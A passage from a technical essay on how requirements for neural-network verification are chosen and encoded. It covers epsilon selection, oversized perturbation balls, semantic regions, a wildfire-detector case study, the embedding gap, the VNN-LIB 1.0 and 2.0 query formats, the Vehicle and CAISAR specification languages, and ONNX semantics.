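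Researchers who test a new algorithm do much the same. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) searches for an ε between 0 and 16/255 for each image, treating a value as too large if the property fails and too small if it holds. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tries 20 values up to 0.4, then moves in steps of 0.002 around the point where the result changes. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) adjusts ε by doubling and averaging to find what it calls "challenging instances". In all three, ε depends on the network and on what the solver can do, not on how the network will be used. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes its values from the ranges common in earlier verification work or picks them by trial, aiming for a neighbourhood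 that is neither trivial nor unrealistic.

Work on a different kind of model puts it bluntly. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) observes that, as far as its authors know, researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. It proposes to calculate them from the success rate of attacks,

η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attacks of size ε) / (ordinary accuracy),

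by fixing a target for η and finding the ε that produces it. This is reproducible, which is an improvement. But the target is another number that somebody has to choose, and a fragile model reaches it at a smaller ε than a sturdy one does. A safety requirement should not become easier because the model is worse.

An alternative to choosing ε in advance is to find the input's local robustness radius, the largest ε at which the property still holds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual method, a binary search that calls the verifier at each step. This produces a measurement instead of a pass or a fail, and the reader must still decide whether the radius is large enough. A good reason for a particular threshold would have to come from the application. For example, an engineer could defend 3/255 after measuring a camera's noise and finding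 that it almost never moved a pixel by more than three steps. None of the benchmarks in the table comes with such a reason.

### Balls that are too large

A larger ε is not always better, even setting aside the extra computation. A proof at 0.4 does imply the same property at 0.1, but the formula assumes that every input in the ball deserves the same label as the centre, and in a large enough ball this is false. In MNIST, for example, with brightness between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, a grey picture with every pixel at 0.5 lies in the ball around every possible digit, so no network could satisfy the property for both a 3 and a 5.

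Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study small changes to a picture that alter the label people would give it but leave the network's answer the same. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a change that people would ignore alters the network's answer. If a ball contains a picture changed in this way, the specification requires a wrong answer for that picture. A perfect classifier would therefore fail verification, and the verifier would report one of its correct answers as the counterexample.

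They also argue that choosing ε more carefully cannot fix this in general. Let x₂ be the closest picture to x that people would label differently, at distance ε*. With a crude distance measure, some picture x₁ that people label the same as x will lie further from x than x₂ does. If ε is at most ε*, the ball leaves out x₁, and the network may mislabel it. If ε is larger, the ball includes x₂, and the network must mislabel it to meet the specification. In their example, pasting a pineapple over the goldfinch in a photograph changes the picture by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is invisible.

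A better distance measure would help, but a perfect one is unattainable because constructing it would be as hard as solving the original classification task. Under a perfect measure, pictures with the same label would always be closer together than pictures with different labels. Anyone could then classify a new picture without error by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest.

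Tramèr and colleagues tested for this problem on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program took images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and found the one closest to the original. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the limit on changes allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

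| Alteration | Share that changed the label people gave |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels changed (about 26 on average when successful) | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The unmodified digits were not a source of confusion, since everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100.

They then ran these pictures through a network that other researchers had certified to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 pictures that the program had altered by that amount, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. Its accuracy was only 63% against the labels that people gave the altered pictures. (The paper's introduction says 60%, but 63% fits the 37% of labels that changed.) On the hand-altered pictures it was 12%.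 Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but it is about agreement with the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the pictures.

Training for robustness reduced agreement with people on the successful alterations at ε = 0.3, from 33% for a network with no special training to 0% for a network trained to resist changes of that size.

It is less clear how much this matters for current benchmarks. MNIST tolerates much larger changes than photographs do, and Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. An ε of 0.4 is about 100 brightness steps, against one to 15 in the competition's photograph benchmarks that give a figure. No person would relabel a photograph because of a one-step change, but the upper end of that range is close to changes that have altered what people see. Tramèr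 and colleagues cite one result in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, and another in which 25/255 reliably fooled people who were labelling CIFAR-10. So most of the epsilons in use are probably too small for the ball to contain many pictures that a person would relabel, or most of the variation that a camera would meet. Better solvers will allow people to prove robustness in larger balls, which will contain more of that variation but also more pictures that a person would relabel.

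### Regions with a physical meaning

If the ball is the wrong shape, it can be replaced with the changes that people actually expect, such as rotation, lighting or movement. Seshia and colleagues describe this approach in general terms as semantic robustness, and the competition includes an example of it, the MetaRoom benchmark. MetaRoom tests whether a network recognises an indoor object when the camera slides along one axis or turns about another. The pictures that a moving camera would take are computed from a dense three-dimensional scan of the room, and the verifier receives the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches.

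The region then corresponds to camera movements measured in metres and degrees, which anyone can compare with the robot's real movements. The report gives 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as typical limits, but no working robot holds its camera that still. The region also lets every pixel vary independently, so it contains many pictures that no camera movement could produce. These extra pictures make a proof harder to obtain but don't invalidate it, and a counterexample may be a picture that could never occur. The approach assumes that the scan matches the room, that the lighting stays the same, and that nobody moves the furniture.

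Another method is to put an image-generating network in front of the network under test and verify the two together. A competition benchmark for an aircraft taxiing system does this. Its inputs are the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error and two "latent" variables that represent changes in the environment and range from −0.8 to 0.8. Unlike position and heading error, the latent variables have no units, so nobody can look up whether this range covers, for example, a wet runway at dusk. The proof is also limited to images the generator can produce.

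When nobody can write down equations for a change, a model can learn it from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generative model on perturbed data and defines the region as what the model can produce. The region should contain something close to each perturbed example, and the model should assign those examples a high probability. The paper proves that the training objective leads to both properties if the model has enough capacity and optimisation succeeds. These guarantees apply only to the kind of perturbed data that people collected, so if they collected no fog, there is no reason to expect fog in the region. Neither guarantee excludes pictures whose correct label has changed.

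The competition also has a benchmark of this type, in which a generative model shears MNIST digits. The region is a ball in the model's latent space, centred on the average shear for the given digit. The region therefore depends on a radius again, and this radius is harder to interpret than a change in brightness.

For text, the safeNLP benchmark defines the region without a radius. It starts with a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, and generates variants by altering characters, altering words or having a language model rephrase the sentence. It then converts all the variants to vectors. The region is the smallest box that contains these vectors, so its size depends on how much the variants differ. Someone still has to judge that the rephrasings preserve the meaning and that every point in the box should get the same answer.

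### Dropping the reference inputs

Global robustness avoids the choice of reference inputs by covering every pair of nearby inputs. As the previous section explained, the strict form is impossible for a classifier that uses more than one label, so researchers restrict it to inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds some threshold τ. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), one version of the property on an ACAS benchmark with ε = 0.001 took 182 seconds to verify at τ = 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at τ = 0.7, and the verifier timed out at τ = 0.6. A higher threshold excludes more of the input space, which leaves less to prove.

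That gives anyone who needs a proof a reason to raise τ. At τ = 0.99, a network that is never more than 98% confident satisfies the property without having to meet any requirement. The threshold also relies on the network's own confidence, which can be high even when the network is wrong. The choice of ε still matters too. On another benchmark, the tool proved the property for every τ from 0.6 upwards at ε = 0.001, but at ε = 0.01 it ran out of time or memory when τ was 0.8 or lower.

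Global properties also bring back the problem of inputs that lie off the data manifold. They cover new inputs, which balls around training data almost never do, but they also cover static, so a network can fail because it treats two nearly identical images of static differently. This matters little for ACAS Xu, which has five named inputs, because most combinations of their values describe a possible encounter. For photographs, I expect most failures to be of no practical interest.

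### A wildfire detector

An industrial project shows what it takes to justify every bound of a region. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) verifies the second of two networks in an airborne wildfire detector made by Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company. The first network picks out suspicious patches in images from a downward-facing infrared camera. The second receives each patch as two frames of 25 by 25 pixels, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and outputs a score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

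The reference inputs are 2,011 patches of fire-free ground from real flight recordings, into which a simulator plants a fire. If b⁽¹⁾ and b⁽²⁾ are the two frames, t is the pattern of the fire and α its intensity, the network's input is

x(α) = (b⁽¹⁾, b⁽²⁾ + αt).

The first property is monotonicity: a stronger fire should not get a lower score. In full, this means comparing every pair of intensities. Refaeli and colleagues verify a weaker version, which compares each intensity only with the baseline:

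for every α from 1 to 2, f(x(α)) ≥ f(x(1)).

A score that rose until α = 1.5 and then fell most of the way back would pass. For verification, a layer added in front of the network takes α as its only input and produces the two frames, so the region is a line segment. All 2,011 queries finished within five minutes. The verifier proved the property for 1,134 patches and refuted it for 877.

A failure rate of 44% is strikingly high for such a modest requirement, and random testing of whole pictures would not have revealed it so clearly. Its implications for safety are harder to judge because the property does not include the alarm threshold τ. A score that dips slightly as the fire grows violates the property but may stay far above τ throughout. Conversely, a network that scored a fire below τ at every intensity could satisfy the property and never raise an alarm.

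The second property does include the threshold. From far away, an early fire is smaller than a pixel, and the camera's optics blur its energy over a square of 5 by 5 pixels. This blur varies slightly between sensors. The network should raise the alarm regardless, so the property requires a score of at least τ for every combination of the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the central pixel, the amount of blur σ, and the intensity I.

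The position runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in each direction, which is the width of the pixel. To set the threshold τ, the team ran the detector over extensive recordings without fires and chose a value at which the average rate of false alarms met an operational requirement. The lower limit on intensity, I₀, comes from Monte Carlo tests, in which they tried the detector on random cases and identified an intensity that it classified correctly. The upper limit reflects the constraints of the sensor, and the range of σ reflects variation in manufacturing. The sensor's manufacturer supplied the function that turns position and blur into 25 pixel values, and had checked it against laboratory measurements.

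This is excellent practice compared with an ε of 1/255, but I₀ is the intensity at which the detector already appeared to work, not the intensity at which a fire becomes worth reporting. A poorer detector would have had a higher I₀ and might have passed just as easily. Verifying the property can establish that the detector has no gaps above I₀, but someone who knows about fires has to judge separately whether I₀ is low enough.

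The manufacturer's function uses operations that verifiers don't support, so the team trained another network, with 18,521 parameters, to imitate it and placed this network in front of the detector. They justify the substitution by the network's errors on the training data and on held-out validation data, which were below the sensor's noise floor. This is good evidence, but it covers only samples, while the rest of the argument covers every point in the region. The imitation could be worse between the samples, and a verifier searches for the worst point. Errors below the noise floor are also harmless only if changes that small don't alter the detector's verdict, and the team did not verify this robustness property. They list verification of the imitating network as future work.

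The paper gives the number of blur queries as 1,698 where it describes the experiment and 2,011 where it reports the results. The outcomes add up to 2,011. The verifier proved the property for 548 patches, refuted it for 212, and reached the four-hour limit on the other 1,251.

In each of the 212 failures, the verifier found a fire at least as strong as I₀, with a blur that the specification counts as plausible, that the detector scored below the threshold. The Monte Carlo tests had not ruled these out, and the team now studies such cases to decide what to add to the training data. We learn much less from the timeouts. Counterexamples took 44 seconds to find on average and proofs took more than two hours, so the property may well hold for most of the unresolved patches, but nobody knows. Even the 548 proofs each cover only one recorded patch of ground. They don't cover patches that the aircraft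 has not yet flown over, just as the MNIST proofs didn't cover new photographs.

Refaeli and colleagues mention refining the bounds of the region as one response to timeouts. Splitting the region into parts and proving each part would leave the guarantee unchanged, but narrowing the blur range until the proof succeeds would make the requirement depend partly on what the solver can prove, as it does in the benchmarks. An outside reader could not tell which method was used, because the limits on blur and intensity are confidential.

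## Writing the requirement as a solver query

Once the limits on a region have been justified, someone has to convert them from metres or English into the numbers that the network receives, then write the requirement as a query, the file of constraints that a verifier reads. A mistake in either of these seemingly clerical steps can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### The embedding gap

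Before data reaches a neural network, other code usually rescales measurements, resizes images or turns words into vectors. Cordeiro and colleagues call this conversion the embedding function, e. A second function, u, turns the network's output back into something the program can use, such as a command to the brakes. The embedding gap is the difference between the program's quantities, which people use to state requirements, and the network's vectors, which a verifier works with.

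Cordeiro and colleagues divide the safety argument for a program s containing a network f into three lemmas. (The notation u∘f∘e means applying e, then f, then u.)

- **Network lemma:** Ξ(f). The network has a property Ξ, stated in terms of vectors.
- **Embedding lemma:** for every network g, if Ξ(g), then Φ(u∘g∘e). Any network with property Ξ, once the conversions surround it, has a property Φ stated in real quantities.
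- **System lemma:** for every function h, if Φ(h), then Ψ(s(h)). Any component with property Φ gives the whole program the property Ψ that people care about.

For the braking network, e divides distance by 100 metres and speed by 40 metres per second, and u applies the brakes when y is positive. Ξ is "y > 0 whenever d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.5". Φ is "the car brakes whenever an obstacle is within 20 metres and the car is moving at 20 metres per second or more". Ψ is "the car stops in time". The network lemma and the embedding lemma are true, but the system lemma is false, because a car moving at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop.

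A neural network verifier proves only the network lemma. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, explains why the same tools can't prove the other lemmas. The system lemma suits an interactive theorem prover, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks them. But these provers work poorly on networks. The largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons, whereas specialised verifiers can handle up to millions. Neither kind of tool suits the embedding lemma. Verifiers can't reason about categories or arbitrary conversion code, and in an interactive prover someone would have to write out Ξ by hand, possibly with conditions on tens of thousands of inputs.

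Researchers usually prove the network lemma, sometimes prove the system lemma for a model of a vehicle, and assume the conversion is correct.

### A scaling error

Suppose the engineer gives the braking requirement to a colleague who thinks the network receives distance divided by 200 metres. The colleague converts "within 20 metres" to d ≤ 0.1 and converts the speeds correctly. Over this region 2v − d is at least 0.9, so the verifier returns UNSAT. The proof is valid, but the network was trained on distance divided by 100 metres, so d ≤ 0.1 means 10 metres and the proof covers only half the distance stated in the safety document.

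The embedding lemma is now false. A network that brakes at d = 0.1 but not at d = 0.15 could satisfy the colleague's Ξ and still fail to brake for an obstacle 15 metres away. This network does brake at 20 metres, so the document's claim is true, but the argument for it is invalid. If someone retrains the network and the claim becomes false, the verifier may well return UNSAT again.

Errors that enlarge the region are easier to catch. A writer who divided by 20 metres would get d ≤ 1, and the verifier could return the counterexample d = 1, v = 0.5, where y = −0.5. The writer would read d = 1 as 20 metres, test the car's software at that distance and see it brake. This mismatch would lead the writer to the wrong divisor. An error that shrinks the region only makes the proof easier, so a team that investigates only failed queries will miss it. A quick check is to run the car's own conversion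 code on 20 metres and compare the result with the bound in the query.

### Categories

Some inputs aren't measurements, such as Cordeiro and colleagues' example of a yes/no input stored as 0 or 1. The exact constraint is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each "or" can greatly increase the computation needed for verification, because ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. The usual solution is to allow every value from 0 to 1, written as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

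This is safe when the verifier succeeds, because a proof for the whole interval includes both ends. The trouble comes when it fails. Imagine that the braking network has a third input w, which is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one, and computes

y − 2(ReLU(w) − 2·ReLU(w − 0.5)).

The added term is zero at both w = 0 and w = 1, so the network brakes as before on any real road. At w = 0.5 the term subtracts 1. Since y can be as low as 0.8 in the original region, the verifier returns a counterexample with a half-wet road, and somebody then has to decide that this failure doesn't matter. With three separate inputs for dry, wet and icy, the relaxed region includes roads that are all three at once.

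### Regions for text

The safeNLP benchmark starts from a requirement written in words. One of its two networks deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, because recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose this when asked. The benchmark's regions are the boxes from the previous section, each drawn around the variants of one sentence.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the network being verified is small: it takes 30 numbers as input, has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and chooses between two classes. The embedding function, which turns sentences into vectors, is itself a neural network, a language model called Sentence-BERT, and the proof does not cover it.

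The proposers can check the variants they generated by running the network on each one, so a proof is useful only for the sentences they didn't think of. The box may contain few of these, because each sentence gives a single point and the box also includes everything between those points. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and a corner may combine the largest first coordinate from one variant with the smallest second coordinate from another. A counterexample may therefore not correspond to any sentence a user could type.

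A natural way of asking the question could also fall outside the box. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by collecting new rephrasings from people and counting how many fall outside. That would be evidence for the embedding lemma, not a proof of it. The lemma only involves dividing by 100 when the input is a distance. Proving it for text would mean showing that sentences with the same meaning fall in the same box, and nobody has a formula for "the same meaning".

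### Faults of VNN-LIB 1.0

Once the requirement is stated in terms of vectors, someone has to write it in a language that verifiers can read. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the principles behind version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, which became the standard choice. A VNN-LIB file lists constraints on input variables X and output variables Y. The network is in a separate ONNX file.

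The constraints describe a counterexample, so the writer has to negate the requirement by hand. For the braking network, the correct query keeps the region and reverses the output condition:

0 ≤ d ≤ 0.2, 0.5 ≤ v ≤ 1, y ≤ 0.

If the negated query is UNSAT, the car always brakes in this region. If the writer forgets to negate the requirement and leaves it as y > 0, the verifier returns SAT with an input on which the car brakes correctly, and the writer will probably notice the mistake. But if the network never brakes in the region, the unnegated query is UNSAT, and the writer records the network as verified.

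Confusing "and" with "or" is harder to spot. If a picture shows a 3, a counterexample is a nearby picture for which *any* of the other nine digits scores at least as high as the 3. If someone joins the nine conditions with "and", the query describes a picture for which *all* nine digits do. The verifier will then return UNSAT for any network that never ranks 3 last.

Reading the query file is a weak safeguard. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of a robustness query for an image classifier with 792 inputs. The full query takes a couple of thousand lines to express a one-line formula. People generate such files with scripts, so trusting the query means trusting the script that produced it.

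Roy and colleagues describe deeper problems with the format itself. Because it had no formal syntax or semantics, nobody could prove that a verifier answered a query correctly or that a script had generated the right query. Users also couldn't specify in a query whether the verifier should reason about exact real numbers or the rounded ones that computers use.

A query was also limited to one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, people first merged them into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the file they verified was then not one that people deploy.

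Several competition benchmarks contain similar workarounds. In one for aircraft taxiing, the permitted output depends on the input, so its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. In the electricity grid benchmark, the requirement involves sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB couldn't express, so its proposers built the calculation into the network. Part of the requirement is now in the network file, where a reader of the specification won't see it. A third benchmark concerns database indexes that use a tree of networks, in which one network's output determines which network runs next. Verifiers didn't support this selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree, and a proof about that network may not hold for the tree.

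### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in 2026. The main obstacle was ONNX, which has no formal semantics and keeps changing, because a query about a network can't have a precise meaning unless the network does.

Their solution is what they call a network theory, a list of everything that a network format must supply before a query about its networks can have a meaning. It includes

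- the types of number available, such as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the values that each type contains;
- representations of networks and of tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions);
- rules for deciding which inputs and outputs a network has;
- the mathematical function that each network computes, and the meaning of arithmetic and comparisons on its numbers.

Roy and colleagues define the rest of VNN-LIB in terms of this list. Given a set of networks M, a query is satisfiable if

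there are inputs X for which every assertion in the query is true of M and X.

When a new version of ONNX appears, someone updates the network theory and leaves the definition of VNN-LIB unchanged. This means VNN-LIB can be defined before ONNX is formalised, but its queries won't have a precise meaning until someone gives a formal account of what an ONNX network computes, which no one has done yet.

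Every input and output now has a declared number type and shape, so a type checker can reject a reference to a pixel outside the image or a comparison between numbers of different types. Anyone who wants the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers must declare this with a special type, `real`, and so accept that the result may not hold for the deployed network. But the types don't record physical units. A distance in metres and a distance in feet can both be 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the type checker would accept the scaling error in the braking query.

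Version 2.0 also allows several networks in a query, and a writer can state that two of them are the same file. This makes monotonicity easy to write. For the braking network, the query declares two copies and describes a counterexample by four constraints:

d₂ ≤ d₁, v₂ ≥ v₁, y₁ > 0, y₂ ≤ 0.

The second car is at least as close and at least as fast as the first, but only the first one brakes.

Some of the old faults remain. The solver still searches for an input that satisfies the query, so people who write VNN-LIB directly must still negate their requirements. The grammar includes multiplication but not sines or cosines, so the electricity grid benchmark would still need part of its requirement encoded in the network.

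Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda to check that its definitions fit together. Agda is an interactive theorem prover that rejects incomplete definitions and mismatched types, which are easy to miss in prose. (Their prose calls the notation "reverse Polish", which would put the operator last, but their grammar puts it first.) Developers can also prove their tools correct against the Agda version. It can show that the standard's definition is coherent, but not that the standard defines what its users need.

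Adoption has been quick. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and four in the extended track came only in that version. Two of those four compare networks or runs on ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when they met a construct they didn't recognise. But support is uneven. SobolBox reads only version 1.0, and only six of the 13 tools appear in the extended track's ranking.

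While the fallback lasts, each regular benchmark exists in two versions. People have to judge whether both describe the same property, without a formal definition of version 1.0 to compare against. The organisers hope to drop the old format next year.

### Compiling a readable specification

A better way to avoid errors in conversion and negation is to let a compiler do both. In Vehicle, a language designed for this, users write the requirement Φ in real quantities, along with the conversions e and u, and the compiler generates the queries that make up Ξ.

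Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a car driving along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. A sensor measures the car's position relative to the centre line. The network receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The system property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. To get there, they require that if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then

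|output + 2 × current reading − previous reading| < 1.25.

The expression inside the bars predicts the car's next position from its last two, after steering. The limit of 1.25 metres can be derived from the other limits. Sensor errors can throw the prediction off by up to 0.75 metres (twice 0.25 for the current reading and once for the previous one), and a shift in the wind can add 1 metre. Adding these to the 1.25 gives 3 metres, which is half the width of the road.

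The conversion adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8, so that the range from −4 to 4 metres becomes 0 to 1. From this the compiler produces two queries. Both limit the inputs x₀ and x₁ to between 0.09375 and 0.90625, which correspond to −3.25 and 3.25 metres. After rearrangement, one adds

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

and the other

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25.

There are two queries because the negation of |z| < 1.25 is "z ≤ −1.25 or z ≥ 1.25". A person deriving all this by hand could easily lose a sign, and a reader couldn't tell from "2.75" that the query is about a road. If the verifier, Marabou, finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

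Without a tool such as Vehicle, people write the requirement three times, for training, for the verifier and for the theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues note that this requires "an informal judgement that each of the three representations encode the same property". Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found training and verification objectives that disagree even for simple robustness. Vehicle generates all three from one text. Its developers have proved in Agda that the translations into verifier queries and training objectives are sound, and that the two are logically equivalent in a general sense. They haven't proved the translation for theorem provers correct, and the compiler itself is written in Haskell, so users still have to trust that it matches the proofs.

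For the car, they exported the verified property to Agda and used it to prove that the car stays on the road. They believe this is the first complete modular proof for such a program to combine both kinds of tool. Agda doesn't check the verifier's reasoning, though proof certificates might one day allow that. It accepts Vehicle's result after Vehicle has confirmed that the network file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, hasn't changed. According to the manual page *Verifying a specification*, Vehicle won't detect a change to the network while verification is running.

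CAISAR is the other main attempt at a higher-level language. The two languages differ in emphasis, but both let users name their definitions, refer to several networks and load a dataset directly instead of copying thousands of pictures into a query.

| | Vehicle | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | its own higher-order language | WhyML, a typed first-order language |
| Tensor sizes checked as types | yes | no |
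| Automatic handling of the embedding gap | yes | no |
| Verifiers | runs only Marabou, but can write VNN-LIB files | runs many, and can make them work together |
| Generates training objectives | yes | no |

CAISAR is more practical for trying several verifiers on one specification. It has been able to write VNN-LIB since June 2023, according to the changelog in OCaml's *package caisar*. Vehicle does more for a safety argument because it covers the embedding lemma and connects the result to a proof about the surrounding program.

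### Requirements that don't fit

A compiler can translate only requirements that the underlying verifier can handle. Vehicle therefore rejects any requirement that multiplies a variable by itself or by another variable, or that mixes "for every" with "there is", as in "for every distance there is some speed at which the car does not brake".

This excludes the requirement that the braking network ought to have had. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second every second, a car travelling at V metres per second needs V²/16 metres to stop, so it should brake whenever the obstacle is within V²/16 metres. The square makes this non-linear. An engineer can get round the problem by splitting the speeds into bands and using the stopping distance for the fastest car in each:

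| Speed in metres per second | Brake for any obstacle within |
|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 39.1 metres |
| 25 to 30 | 56.3 metres |
| 30 to 35 | 76.6 metres |
| 35 to 40 | 100 metres |

The braking network passes all four queries, with y never below about 0.25. The bands require slightly more than the formula does, so a network that passes them also meets the original requirement. But the engineer works that out before using the compiler. If the engineer had used the slowest car in each band, the queries would have been just as tidy, but some cars would have been left braking too late.

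If the compiler is sound, the queries have the same meaning as the specification, so a reader can rely on the specification. It is also much easier to check than the queries. A road engineer who sees "within 20 metres" beside "20 metres per second" may well object that the car can't stop in that distance. Anyone looking at d ≤ 0.2 is unlikely to think of that objection.

The compiler can't detect that problem or check whether the numbers in the text are true. In the crosswind example, the limits leave no margin. If the real sensor can be off by 0.3 metres, the same arithmetic gives 3.15 metres, and the car may leave the road even though every proof is valid. Daggitt and colleagues also say that their approach isn't easy to apply to language or vision, where there is no clear criterion of correctness to write down.

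Even the scaling error can still occur. If the specification divides by 200 metres and the car's software divides by 100, Vehicle will produce d ≤ 0.1. The mistake is at least visible in a single line, but a reviewer could catch it only by comparing that line with the car's code.

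## Translating the trained network into a mathematical model

Even a correct query is about the network in the accompanying ONNX file, not the program that will run in the car. A team usually trains a network in a framework such as PyTorch, exports it to ONNX and gives the file to a verifier, which builds its own mathematical model. Separately, the team turns the trained network into software for the car's computer. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap. They note that ONNX has no translation back to the original network, although most papers on verification rest on the implicit assumption that a guarantee about the ONNX copy extends to the original.

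### From layers to constraints

A mixed-integer solver needs the either-or in each ReLU in the form of inequalities. Suppose bound propagation has shown that a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities for the neuron's output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities give y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth give y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. For z between l and u, the four inequalities therefore describe ReLU exactly.

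In the braking network, the first neuron receives z = 2v − d. If d and v each range from 0 to 1, then l = −1 and u = 2, and the last two inequalities become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 1 − a. To avoid trying both values of a, a verifier can let a take any value from 0 to 1. The permitted pairs of z and y then fill a triangle whose upper edge is the line y = 2(z + 1)/3. At z = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 2/3.

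Other functions have no straight pieces, so splitting into cases can't make them linear. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), for example, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along a smooth curve. A verifier can enclose this curve between two straight lines. As z goes from 0 to 2, the curve rises from 0.5 to about 0.881 and gradually flattens, so it lies above the line joining its ends and below its tangent at z = 0. At z = 1, the two lines allow any output from 0.690 to 0.75, while the true output is 0.731. Splitting the range into shorter pieces brings the lines closer to the curve.

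The triangle and the two lines are over-approximations, because they allow everything the neuron can do and some things it can't. A proof for the enlarged set also covers the network, so verification remains sound. But it is no longer complete, because a proof can fail on a combination of values that never occurs in the network.

An encoding that leaves out something the network can do is unsound. Suppose a programming slip sets u to 1 for the braking neuron. The third inequality becomes y ≤ a, so y can't exceed 1, and since y ≥ z, the solver discards every input with 2v − d above 1. Those inputs describe fast cars close to an obstacle. The solver could return UNSAT for a network that fails only on those inputs, and its answer would look the same as a correct one.

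### Conversions written by hand

People write most of the translation by hand, so they can introduce mistakes. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion of networks to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. Developers of verifiers also usually have to write a new module for each type of layer. In a bound-propagation tool, the module computes the range of the layer's output. In an SMT-based tool, it generates the constraints, simplifies them and checks whether they can be satisfied. Developers typically write separate modules for ReLU, the absolute value and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. All three functions consist of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so their code is nearly the same, and developers can easily copy a mistake or forget to change a slope.

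A team can run the original network and the ONNX copy on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This takes little effort and catches obvious errors, but like any testing it can miss subtle ones.

Proving a conversion correct would require a formal semantics, which ONNX lacks. When Cordeiro and colleagues looked up the convolution operator in September 2024, the documentation said only that it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Mathematics textbooks reverse the filter first, but machine learning libraries don't. For the filter (1, 0, −1) and three pixels with brightness 0, 0 and 1, the libraries compute −1 and the textbook formula gives 1. Developers of verifiers are unlikely to get this wrong, but they rely on knowing the libraries' convention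 from PyTorch. For several other operators, the ONNX documentation refers readers to PyTorch, TensorFlow or NumPy for the details.

The ONNX standard had gone through 18 sets of operators by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023). An update can change what an existing operator does, so a proof about an ONNX file is a proof about that file under one version of the standard. Roy and colleagues stress that people should record the version with each result, and say that people sometimes omit it. A file may also break the standard without being caught. The ONNX developers warn in their security documentation that loading a model doesn't run their checker, and that even a file that passes validation may contain nodes that violate the specification.

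### Giving ONNX a precise meaning

In 2024, members of the ONNX community formed the Safety-Related Profile working group, also called SONNX, to define a subset of ONNX precisely enough for safety-critical systems. *Dependable AI*, a news page from member company Critical Software, lists Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations ONERA and CEA among the other members. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference presentation, Eric Jenn of the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry explained that the group wants to meet industrial safety requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard. Roy and colleagues report that the group had announced no release date as of 2026.

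The public code collection *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* documents several operators, describing each in words, in mathematics and by example. People turn each description into a formal specification in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. They then write an implementation, prove that it satisfies the specification and extract C code from it. Critical Software reports a second paper that does the same for whole graphs of operators, and suggests that engineers test faster implementations against the verified code.

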